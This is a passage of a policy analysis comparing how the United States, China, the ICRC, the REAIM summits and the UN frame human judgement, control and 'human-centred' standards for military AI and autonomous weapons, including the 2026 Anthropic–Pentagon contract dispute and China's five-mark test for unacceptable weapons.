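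### The case against "control"

The United States rejects an international duty to exercise control, but it does not object to every use of the word "control". The June memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

American delegates argue that the law of war already demands human judgement where it is needed, in telling fighters from civilians, weighing proportionality and taking precautions. According to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), Pakistan replied in March 2026 that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present dangers, not whether its wording appears in older law. The American argument still has some force, because deciding whether expected deaths are excessive requires judgement, whereas the treaties do not mention an abort link.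 But a duty of control might oblige a ministry to buy munitions with an adjustable search area, which existing law does not.

The delegates' best argument is that no single threshold suits every weapon. A rule that made a person consider each target would stop a ship from defending itself against a missile salvo, and a rule loose enough for the ship would permit far too much in a town. But thresholds can differ by weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, a defensive weapon is exempt from senior review only if an operator supervises it and it targets objects rather than people. States could set minimum conditions for other classes of weapon in the same way, and the Lieber Institute's article itself recommends stricter tiers of control for high-risk functions.

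The United States maintains that commanders and operators are responsible for the use of force, and that focusing too much on technical control over machines can obscure this. An override button that nobody has time to press would meet many definitions of control while letting everyone avoid thinking about the attack. This is a fair criticism of badly written rules. But a commander who is accountable for an attack needs some means of changing it, because otherwise accountability only means deciding in advance whom to blame.

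American delegates also worry that fixed standards would slow their forces against enemies who ignore those standards. This objection concerns the military disadvantage of following a rule, so it would apply equally to a perfectly clear one.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

At the March 2026 session in Geneva, the draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to Varella, many delegations objected that this wording was too weak to protect civilians.

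The American wording would drop both control and the requirement that human involvement suit the context. That requirement would at least have allowed a critic to argue that an arrangement adequate at sea was inadequate in a city. Substituting the American phrase would keep the draft's specific limits but remove the general duty of control behind them.

The proposal's "good faith" requirement is a test of honesty. American military lawyers have long held that commanders must decide in good faith on the information they have at the time, a standard that protects officers from being condemned with hindsight. But an honest officer can be badly informed. Suppose a commander sincerely believes that few civilians use a road, launches munitions over 100 square kilometres and destroys a civilian truck. The commander acted in good faith but may not have been careful. The proposal does not specify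 whether "care" requires someone to count the traffic first or only requires the commander to follow procedure.

### The Political Declaration

The United States has sought other governments' support for similar language. At the first REAIM summit, in February 2023, the State Department launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and issued a revised version that November. The declaration's ten voluntary measures include legal reviews, testing, senior oversight of high-consequence uses and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

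The 2023 Political Declaration is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers all military AI, including software such as Maven. It asks states to train the people who use these systems to make "context-informed judgments" and to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The February version also called for "human control and involvement" in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out.

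The declaration creates no legal duty and no body to monitor it. US support for it now looks weak. The June 2026 memorandum sets out American policy on military AI without mentioning the declaration, and the United States opposed UN resolutions on military AI in November 2025. Other governments can still cite the declaration and apply it to their own forces, but it is a poor predictor of what the Pentagon will do.

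### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in early 2026 showed how much the American formula leaves open. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, barred customers from using it for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Hegseth had instructed the department in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk".

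Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Directive 3000.09 leaves that judgment to the department's testers and its three senior officials, who may approve a fully autonomous weapon if the evidence satisfies them. Anthropic wanted a restriction that would apply whatever those officials decided. The Pentagon's refusal is understandable, because a supplier that can veto lawful operations takes over a decision that belongs to an elected government and its commanders. The June memorandum went further, telling agencies to ensure that no company can, without approval, disable or materially alter an AI system on which the armed forces depend.

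Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement. The reported wording bars the department from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read literally, the clause may forbid very little, although it sounds close to what Anthropic wanted, because the United States denies that the law of war contains a duty of control and Directive 3000.09 requires judgement instead. The department can also change its policy, and within months it had orders to revise the directive.

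The courts have split over the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account of both decisions, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The rulings concerned speech and supply-chain security, and did not change the meaning of "appropriate".

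### Whether anything can fail the standard

Critics of the American formula say that it sets no minimum level of judgement, so whatever an officer did can be called appropriate to the circumstances. The Lieber Institute's article, which is broadly sympathetic to the United States, concedes that reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza show how flexible judgement can shrink to nominal oversight when software produces more targets than people can examine.

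The United States answers that the standard can be enforced in two ways, because reviewers can reject a weapon and military courts can punish a commander who breaks the law of war. This answer is largely convincing when applied to machines. A munition would fail the directive if it had no limit on its flight time or if trained operators could not understand its screens.

The argument is much less convincing for the people using the systems. The directive sets no limit on pace, so an officer who approves two hundred of Maven's suggestions before morning has not broken it. A court might step in after an unlawful strike, but it would be judging that strike, and the officer could have worked at the same pace for months beforehand without breaching the directive. The Pentagon could answer part of the criticism without revealing secrets about its weapons by publishing how many the three officials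 have reviewed and whether they have ever rejected one for leaving too little to human judgement.

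## What "human-centred" requires: the Red Cross, the summits and the UN

"Human-centred", also written "human-centric", is the broadest of the four formulas. Diplomats apply it to all military AI, including software such as Maven. Its weakness is that it leaves unclear which human is at the centre. That human may be the person who makes a decision and answers for it, the person the army must protect, or the person who has to use the system, depending on the document and sometimes on the paragraph.

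The person who decides is an officer or commander, and putting this person at the centre means much the same as human control or human judgement. The person to protect is usually a civilian near the target, but may be a prisoner or a wounded soldier, and may not know that the software exists. The person who uses the system is often the same officer who decides, but here the concern is that engineers should design the screen for someone with limited attention and training. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, find this concern in the US-led Political Declaration, which has a paragraph on user-oriented design.

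These aims can conflict, and someone then has to decide whose interests come first. If engineers redesign a targeting screen so that an officer can approve a suggestion with one tap instead of six, the work becomes easier, and the army could fairly call the screen human-centred. But the officer may then spend less time on each target and so contribute less to the decision. Similarly, a munition might break off its dive whenever its camera detects a child, with no way for the operator to overrule it. If the software works, civilians are safer, but the operator has less control over the strike.

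### The Red Cross's approach

The ICRC's 2019 paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict is subtitled "a human-centred approach". Although the ICRC exists to protect people affected by war, most of the paper's recommendations concern the people who make decisions. The ICRC argues that the law of war places duties on people, so people must make the decisions it governs. It wants AI to remain a tool that supports their judgement, especially when a decision puts someone's life at risk.

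The paper covers robotic weapons, cyber and information operations, and military decision-making, and the ICRC thought the effect on decision-making might be the most far-reaching. Software that studies and predicts people's behaviour can influence whom an army attacks, whom it detains and for how long. If an algorithm wrongly marks a man as dangerous, he could spend months in a camp, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not protect him because no weapon was used.

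For decision-support systems, the ICRC asks that armed forces understand how predictable and reliable the software is, that users can understand its output, and that the data be checked for bias. It also wants people to decide at human speed rather than machine speed. This last request is the most demanding because it limits how much an army can do with the software it has bought.

The officer with two hundred of Maven's suggestions to clear before morning has less than two and a half minutes for each over an eight-hour night. If a proper check against a second source takes ten minutes, the officer can finish only 48. The army would then need five officers on the shift, or a list about a quarter as long. The ICRC does not set a number of minutes, and it would be hard to choose one for every kind of target. But an army could measure how long a proper check takes in an exercise and staff its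 headquarters accordingly.

Slower checking would also put civilians at risk. A crew can fire rockets at a town and drive off within ten minutes, so an officer who always takes that long to check will let some launchers escape to fire again. An army that takes the ICRC's approach seriously would therefore need more people on watch, and could not simply tell the existing ones to take their time.

### Three summits, three documents

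The first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a Call to Action. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an expert commission that the Netherlands launched at the summit, counts 58 states that endorsed it. The United States and China both did so. The Call to Action was mainly about the people who make decisions with AI. It called for "human oversight" of AI systems, with allowance for the limits on people's time and capacity, and stated that people remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

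The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced a longer text, the Blueprint for Action, after a round of regional consultations. The Blueprint states that AI applications "should be ethical and human-centric" (REAIM, 2024). It does not define "human-centric", but its other clauses refer to all three kinds of human.

Most of them concern the person who decides. Responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines", and armies should maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". That wording combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and "appropriate" lets each government decide how much of either it needs.

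The Blueprint mentions protecting civilians as one of the benefits AI may bring, through greater precision and a better picture of the battlefield. Civilian protection thus becomes a reason to use more AI. The claimed benefit may prove real, but GC REAIM found "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. It also cites repeated failures to meet legal obligations, including cases where systems misclassified civilians.

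The Blueprint asks that personnel who use a system be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" its outputs. "Trust" fits awkwardly in that list, because an officer who trusts a poor system is more dangerous than one who doubts it. An army should want its personnel to trust a system only as much as the system's record justifies.

This clause about users is still the most useful one for judging Maven. The Blueprint lists decision-support systems for combat operations among the uses that deserve particular attention. An army whose officer approves two hundred suggestions a night can truthfully say that a human remains responsible, and can argue that approval is appropriate involvement. But if the officer has no way to see why the software marked a given lorry, the army would have more trouble showing that the officer can explain or trace that output.

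Lee reports in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* that 96 nations sent government representatives to Seoul. GC REAIM reports 63 endorsements of the Blueprint. The United States endorsed it, but China did not.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the closing declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did. That is about 41%, compared with about 66% for Seoul, although the Seoul total may include governments that signed after the summit. The A Coruña declaration again affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI.

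Neither refusal seems to have much to do with the human role. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter whose article Geopolitechs summarises, attributes China's decision to doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use" and to a fear that the framework would entrench Western countries' lead. Jin says the United States refused because it wants to keep developing and deploying the technology quickly. These explanations are not official, and Jin describes the rules Washington refused as "binding", although the declaration was not. At the same summit, China's delegation promoted its own people-centred formula and said that weapons must always remain under human control.

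### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024. In it, states affirm that international humanitarian law and human rights law apply "throughout the life cycle" of military AI, and stress the importance of its "responsible application" (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024, reproduced by Digital Watch).

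The reference to human rights law is important for the people who need protection. Humanitarian law mostly applies during armed conflict, but soldiers also use AI to watch borders and search for terrorists in peacetime. If an army's software wrongly flags someone at a border crossing, the rule of proportionality in attack doesn't help them. Human rights law gives them a claim to privacy and fair treatment, if a court is willing to hear it.

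The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft in November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it, while the United States and China voted in favour.

The resolution called for the secretary-general to collect views and write a report, which appeared in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes it as the first report by a secretary-general on the subject. The follow-up resolution, 80/58, set up the three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The full Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China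 again voted in favour, but this time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, the Arms Control Association reported. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices. The meeting was required to produce only a factual summary for the next session, according to the text on UNODA's meeting page, so "a global governance regime" is a strong description of it. But the delegation was objecting to where the process was heading, and the process has since grown. On 30 October the First Committee adopted a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured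 dialogue" on responsible military use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), which is more than an informal exchange but still far from a regime.

The records of the two largest military powers are hard to explain by the wording on humans, and the forum seems to have mattered more to both. The United States accepted the summit texts of 2023 and 2024 and the first Assembly resolution, then, after a change of administration, rejected a similar resolution in 2025 and the summit declaration in 2026. China has supported the Assembly's resolutions but stayed out of the last two summit texts, and its delegate in A Coruña spoke of supporting the UN "in playing its due role".

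#### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because the exact wording divided states. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The UN lists the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom among the nine opponents.

Yet GC REAIM notes that all four, and China, have committed in some form to having humans make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible if the commitment covers only the final decision. A president could personally order a launch based on a warning that software has filtered, ranked and summarised. The Assembly's wording would also require human control and oversight of the systems that carry the warning. So would the Seoul Blueprint, which calls for human control and involvement in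 all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed those words in Seoul, ten months after dropping similar wording from its own Political Declaration.

### Duties from design to retirement

Afina and Persi Paoli complain that efforts to govern military AI leave the specifics of implementation "consistently missing from the picture". *Responsible by Design*, the report of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), is the fullest attempt so far to supply them. The commission's eighteen members include Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its autonomous weapons directive, and Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher who helped develop the idea of tracking and tracing.

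The commission's three guiding principles happen to match the three kinds of human. Military AI must comply with international law to preserve human life. Engineers must build it so that ultimate responsibility for critical decisions stays with human operators. Institutions must give the people who work with it the training and tools to understand what they are doing. The commission does not present these principles as three meanings of "human-centred" or discuss what an army should do when they conflict.

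Its more concrete recommendations cover a system's life cycle, from the first idea to retirement. An army should map who is responsible for what at each stage. This would address the split that van den Hoven described with Santoni de Sio, between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who do not. The army should also keep an audit trail that records the training data, the settings, later software changes, the system's outputs and the points at which people intervened. Staff need a way to report malfunctions, enemy tricks and breaches of policy.

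GC REAIM wants training that counters automation bias and the loss of skills that can follow when software does the work. It suggests that armies adopt something like "human readiness levels", a scale for whether a system is fit for people to use, like the scales engineers use for technical maturity. It also wants armies to spend enough on testing that decision-makers can have as much confidence in an AI system as in a comparable system without AI. Systems that keep learning in the field need more frequent tests, and lawyers should carry out further audits after deployment.

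In the truck example, a collapsed bridge sent civilian drivers onto mud tracks, where the software often mistook their trucks for military ones. Incident reports would alert the people responsible for the software after the first wrong strikes. The audit trail would show that its training pictures had few civilian trucks on mud, and testers could examine it again under the new conditions. These duties would not save the first drivers, but careful review of the training data before deployment might, and GC REAIM asks for that too.

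The report also describes some design techniques. One is to set boundaries in advance that a system cannot cross, much as aircraft software can stop a pilot from exceeding certain limits. Another is to give operators "defeaters", signals that give them reason to doubt a recommendation. A targeting screen might warn an officer that a second sensor contradicts the first, or that the software has little data on this kind of vehicle. Such warnings would help both the officer and people near the target, provided the warnings are rare enough that the officer keeps reading them.

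The commission wants engineers to ensure that operators keep ultimate responsibility for critical decisions. But it also stresses that developers should find and reduce risks early, because end-users may have "limited capacity to resolve systemic flaws". Both statements are reasonable, but together they could leave Maven's officer answering for a fault that only an engineer could have found. The commission's remedy is a map of responsibilities, which would work only if it named engineers and procurement officials and if they faced consequences when their part went wrong.

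States would still do most of the checking themselves. GC REAIM recommends national policies, internal reporting and audits, and accepts that armies cannot fully disclose documents about classified systems. It cites a civilian example from Canada, where officials must publish algorithmic impact assessments that sort government systems into four levels of impact. It offers no military equivalent of this public record. Its recommendations are not binding, so an army that kept no audit trail would not be breaking a rule.

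### Can an army fail to be human-centred?

The usual complaint about "human-centred" is that no army could ever breach it, because the term sets no threshold. A ministry can choose whichever human is easiest to satisfy. It can improve the operator's screen, point to the officer who signs off, or claim that greater precision protects civilians, and call the result human-centred each time. By contrast, a munition with no limit on its search area would plainly conflict with the draft that negotiators in Geneva have been working on.

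A vague phrase can also do harm by drawing attention away from law that is already precise. In its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the UN secretary-general in 2025, GC REAIM warned against new terms without clear definitions, and against using them to "circumvent or obscure existing legal obligations". It also concluded that legal and ethical responsibility should remain "human-centred", but did not define the term.

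Defenders of the wide phrase can reply that it covers systems that weapons rules miss. The Republic of Korea, which sponsors the Assembly's resolutions with the Netherlands, devoted its submission under resolution 79/239 to military AI other than autonomous weapons, such as intelligence gathering, logistics and surveillance. The Geneva draft's limits on targets, duration and area would not help a prisoner whom software has misjudged, or slow the rate at which Maven's officer approves strikes. A wide phrase also makes it easier to bring in governments that have little military AI and no settled view on autonomous weapons, which may partly explain the 171 votes in October 2026.

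This reply shows that decision-support systems need rules, and the ICRC deserves credit for drawing attention to them in 2019. But the reply does not show that "human-centred" is a rule. Humanitarian law already requires an officer using Maven to take feasible precautions, whether or not a summit calls the software human-centric. The officer still lacks a standard for how much time and information a proper check needs, and neither the Blueprint nor the commission's report provides one.

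States could build such a standard from what the documents already contain. The Blueprint asks that personnel be able to explain and trace a system's output, and GC REAIM asks for records of what the system recommended and where people intervened. An inspector could take twenty approvals at random from the previous night's log, check how long each one took, and ask the officer why the software had marked the target and what else had supported the strike. A government could decide in advance how many unanswered questions would lead it to withdraw the system from service. An army could fail this test, and running it would not require a treaty or the disclosure of targets to another state.

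## What "people-centred" requires: China's formula

The International Committee of the Red Cross's (ICRC) "human-centred" and China's "people-centred" are the same phrase in Chinese. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) is subtitled "A human-centred approach". The Chinese edition, *武装冲突中的人工智能与机器学习* (2019), uses 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*) for "human-centred". Chinese diplomats also use 以人为本 for military AI, and official English versions usually translate it as "people-centred".

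A Chinese reader would therefore see only one formula, and part of the apparent difference between the ICRC and China comes from translation. The rest of the difference is real, because China's leaders have used the phrase for more than twenty years and its diplomats have attached claims to it that the ICRC did not make.

### The phrase and its translation

*Yi ren wei ben* literally means "take people as the root". *Yi* and *wei* together mean "take as", *ben* is a root or basis, and *ren* can be a person, people or human beings in general. Chinese nouns have no plural ending to narrow down *ren*, so an English translator has to choose. "Human-centred" suggests a contrast with machines, while "people-centred" sounds more like a government's promise to its citizens.

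The phrase entered modern Chinese politics as a promise of that kind. Fewsmith, in *Promoting the Scientific Development Concept*, finds it in the decision of a Communist Party plenum in October 2003 and translates it as "take people as the main thing". It became part of the doctrine of Hu Jintao, then the Party's leader, who wanted officials to stop chasing growth figures while poorer inland regions fell behind. Translations also varied in the glossaries of the state newspaper, China Daily, which used "putting people first" in *Scientific Outlook on Development 科学发展观* (2007) and "people-orientated" five months later in *科学发展观 Scientific Outlook on Development* (2008).

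Party theorists claim the formula has a much older root. Cheng and Jia, in *The Historical Transformation and Contemporary Interpretation of People-Oriented Culture*, trace it to *minben*, the ancient teaching that the people are the basis of the state. In that tradition a good ruler looks after the people, but they do not choose the ruler or the policy.

Critics think the vagueness of *ren* is useful to the Party. *People-centred*, an entry in Decoding China's dictionary of Chinese political terms, argues that Beijing's usage blurs the individual, the people as a collective and the nation, at the expense of individual rights. Under Xi Jinping the Party has also promoted a second slogan, *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, "taking the people as the centre". *Renmin* is the political word for "the people", on whose behalf the Party claims to rule. Official English translates both slogans as "people-centred",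 which makes them hard to tell apart.

In the military texts, *ren* mostly means humans as opposed to machines. The Chinese original of China's 2025 submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, makes humankind (*renlei*) the final bearer of responsibility. This rules out blaming the software, but a court martial can only try individuals, and the document does not name a responsible rank or role.

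English translations of the phrase still vary. The Chinese submission uses "*yi ren wei ben* military AI", which the official English version expands to "a people-centered approach in military applications of AI". The English text of a foreign ministry statement that Geopolitechs published in February 2026 uses both "human-centered" and "people-centered". Three months later, *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), published in China Daily, used "human-centered" for new guidelines on civilian AI. Most likely, diplomats keep the established English translation of a Party slogan, while people writing about technology adopt the term that the rest of the world uses for AI.

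Aid workers also use "people-centred", independently of China, to describe programmes that give communities a say, especially people officials seldom hear from. Applied to military AI, this would mean asking civilians near the fighting how the software had affected them and giving them a way to complain. Chinese documents call for fewer civilian casualties and respect for human dignity, but they do not give those civilians a role.

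### The Chinese texts, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021, China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the CCW's review conference. The paper already contains nearly everything that Chinese diplomats now group under "people-centered", although its English text does not use that term. It asks states to put people's well-being "front and center", which looks like another translation of *yi ren wei ben*. Under the paper, weapons must be under human control, states must try to ensure that a person can suspend them "at any time", and operators need training. Major powers should not seek absolute military advantage or use their lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty, and each state should regulate its systems by tier and category.

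In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is mostly about civilian AI but calls on states, especially major ones, to be prudent with military uses. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists the initiative among China's arms-control positions. In November 2023 a defence spokesman, Wu Qian, linked the initiative to *yi ren wei ben* and to weapons. The defence ministry published his answer in Chinese and English as *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). In the Chinese version, Wu wanted the weapons to be "always" under human control, but the English version omits "always".

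At the Seoul summit in September 2024, the Chinese delegation presented five principles, including a people-centred approach (Global Times, *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit*, 2024). China did not sign the summit's Blueprint for Action (Fortune, 2024), although the Blueprint's term "human-centric" would very likely be translated into Chinese as *yi ren wei ben*. China's foreign ministry did not explain the decision and said only that other delegations had recognised its principles.

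The fullest version of China's formula is in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which uses the phrase in two senses. As the second of five principles, "people-centered" covers human responsibility, human control of weapons, and dignity and human rights. It also names the whole concept, which includes the principles on restraint between major powers, "AI for good", agile governance and multilateralism. The content of the second principle has also changed. In 2025 humanitarian law came under "AI for good", but by the A Coruña summit in February 2026 the Chinese delegation had moved it into the people-centred principle.

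Between those two dates, in November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an arms-control white paper in English. It calls for "human primacy" and holds that human beings "rather than weapons" should decide the outcome of a war. Mao Zedong wrote much the same in 1938, with rifles and artillery in mind. The white paper also says human control is needed "to prevent unauthorized actions", which means keeping weapons under the chain of command. That overlaps with the campaigners' aim of protecting people near the target, but a weapon under the chain of command can still be used on the wrong village.

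In March 2026 a journalist asked China's Ministry of National Defense about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, the issue behind the Anthropic dispute. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death, and mentioned *The Terminator*. The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. "Human primacy" in the English version translates *you ren zhudao*, "led by humans". In the English version, Jiang also says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. This clause is missing from the Chinese version, but Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put it in the first sentence.

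The difference probably arose because someone in the translation office added a stock sentence. The ministry does not always make the stronger promise to foreigners, since Wu's 2023 statement was firmer in Chinese than in English. Still, the omission shows how loosely the formula's parts are connected, because one as important as control of weapons could drop out of a statement on the subject without anybody correcting it. Three months later the clause was back. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports the ambassador asking for human control "at all times".

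### How it differs from human control

China's formula includes human control, along with claims about how states should treat each other. It contains few tests that an operator or a weapon could fail.

| Part of the formula | Whom it addresses | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of weapons, with suspension at any time | Designers and commanders | A weapon that nobody can stop after launch |
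| Respect for humanitarian law | Armed forces | An unlawful attack, as under existing law |
| No pursuit of absolute military advantage | Major powers | Unclear, because no Chinese text defines "absolute" |
| Respect for sovereignty | All states | Aggression, which the UN Charter already forbids |
| Tiered management of systems | Each government at home | Very little, because each government designs its own tiers |

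Suppose a country invades its neighbour with loitering munitions, and a trained operator watches every dive and can abort it. The invasion could satisfy a strict rule on human control, but it would breach the Chinese formula because the invader has used AI against another state's sovereignty. If the neighbour defends itself with munitions that nobody supervises, it has respected sovereignty and has hardly sought absolute advantage, but it has failed the formula's requirement for human control.

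The first case is a reasonable argument for the wider formula. Rules on human control govern how an army fights, not whether it should fight. They also do not restrain an arms race, since two rivals could each build a hundred thousand perfectly supervised drones and both end up less safe. Older arms-control treaties addressed this kind of problem by limiting numbers, and China is right that a rule about operators does not address it.

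The Chinese texts do not limit numbers either. A ministry accused of seeking absolute advantage can reply that it only wants to keep up. Whether the sovereignty clause applies depends on whose territory is in question. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so by its reading an attack on the island would not violate another country's sovereignty.

These clauses make more sense as a complaint about the United States. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) describe how American restrictions on advanced chips, which began with supercomputing laboratories in 2015, made escaping technological isolation one of China's main aims abroad. The 2021 position paper accordingly opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and calls for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science. Qiao-Franco and van Beek also note that *anquan*, the word translated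 as "safe" in China's promise of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, covers both safety and security, including national security. A Chinese official who asks for *anquan* AI may therefore be concerned about a munition hitting the wrong truck or about a foreign supplier cutting off chips.

Tiered management could become the most practical part of China's formula. In a 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, China asked the Geneva experts to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people. The Pentagon's directive uses similar distinctions to decide which weapons senior officials must review. China's submissions recommend tiers but don't describe any, whereas the American tiers are public, so an outsider can look up where a weapon such as the Harpy would fall.

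The control clause may not help the officer who approves Maven's suggestions, because it covers "relevant weapon systems" and Maven may not be one. Jiang's warning about AI that excessively affects war decisions addresses the officer's problem more directly than anything else Beijing has published. It would apply to a headquarters where people approve whatever the system suggests, but the ministry has not explained how much influence is excessive. Training is the only thing China clearly calls for on the officer's behalf in these texts.

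### The five marks of an "unacceptable" weapon

China has come closest to a precise test in Geneva. In 2018 it proposed five features that define a lethal autonomous weapon, and in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) they became the marks of an "unacceptable" one:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
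3. Impossibility of termination: once started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested banning weapons that have all five features, on the model of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. At the July 2022 session, Canada worried that requiring lethality would leave non-lethal weapons unregulated. The Chinese delegation replied that the five features belong together and that nobody should single one out (Acheson 2022, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*).

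If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban covers almost nothing. A Harpy would lack at least two of them even if its crew could never call it back, because it attacks only radars, so it is not indiscriminate in this sense, and it does not learn. The truck-hunting munitions would also fall outside the ban. If their software often mistook civilian trucks for military ones, they would be disastrous on a busy road, but they would still be searching for military trucks, and their software would not change after launch.

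A much worse machine would also fall outside the definition. A drone that kills everyone it finds, accepts no commands and cannot be switched off has only four of the five characteristics if its software never changes. The same is true of a drone that learns and kills everyone but has a working stop button.

Probably no commander would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it could turn on the army that launched it and nobody could stop it. It would already be unlawful, since humanitarian law forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a military target. The comparison with blinding lasers therefore overstates what a ban on such weapons would achieve. When states banned blinding lasers in 1995, manufacturers were already offering them for sale, including one in China.

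The paper also describes "acceptable" weapons. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it "at any time", and it must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. A munition that continues its attack after an enemy jams the radio link would not be acceptable, nor would a Harpy that its crew cannot recall. China's wording is stricter here than the Pentagon's directive, which does not require an override for every autonomous weapon.

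That leaves a large gap between the two classes. For example, a munition that nobody can recall, but that aims at military trucks and does not learn, is neither "unacceptable" nor "acceptable". China wanted states to ban unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, but did not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither class. The proposal would be among the most restrictive in Geneva if all such weapons were forbidden, and among the weakest if they were all allowed. The delegation's insistence on all five marks suggests the weaker reading, as do the paper's warning that broad prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence and its advice that each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation".

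A narrow ban has some merit. The blinding-laser protocol is also narrow, and most parties to the convention have accepted it, including countries that would have refused a general ban on military lasers. China could argue that a first agreement on the worst machines would make a second one easier. The fifth mark addresses a real fear that a weapon might change in the field into something its testers never examined. It would be a serious restriction if it were enough on its own to ban a weapon, but the ban covers only weapons with all five marks, so any weapon that does not learn is exempt.

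### Doctrine and practice

China is building its military around AI while its diplomats promote restraint. The official term for putting AI into weapons, command and most other military work is *zhinenghua*, usually translated as "intelligentisation". *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a Taiwanese study of the policy's development and challenges, links the policy's rise to Xi's report to the 2017 Party congress and to the 2019 defence white paper, which announced that intelligentised warfare was on the horizon. Chinese commanders and strategists have debated the concept widely since then.

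At A Coruña, the Chinese foreign ministry's delegation called intelligentisation a major trend in armed forces worldwide and said that China would pursue it without joining an arms race. The November 2025 white paper repeats both promises, although the English version refers to advancing China's "military intelligence", presumably a wording error, since the term suggests espionage. Whether a country can follow "global military revolution trends" and stay out of an arms race depends on what its rivals think it is doing. The Pentagon also describes its programmes as a response to others.

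Little is known about what a Chinese operator must do before an attack. Beijing has published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's directive. As a party to the 1977 protocol, China must review the legality of new weapons. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, complains in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that Beijing offers "precious little visibility" into those reviews, though other major powers also disclose little.

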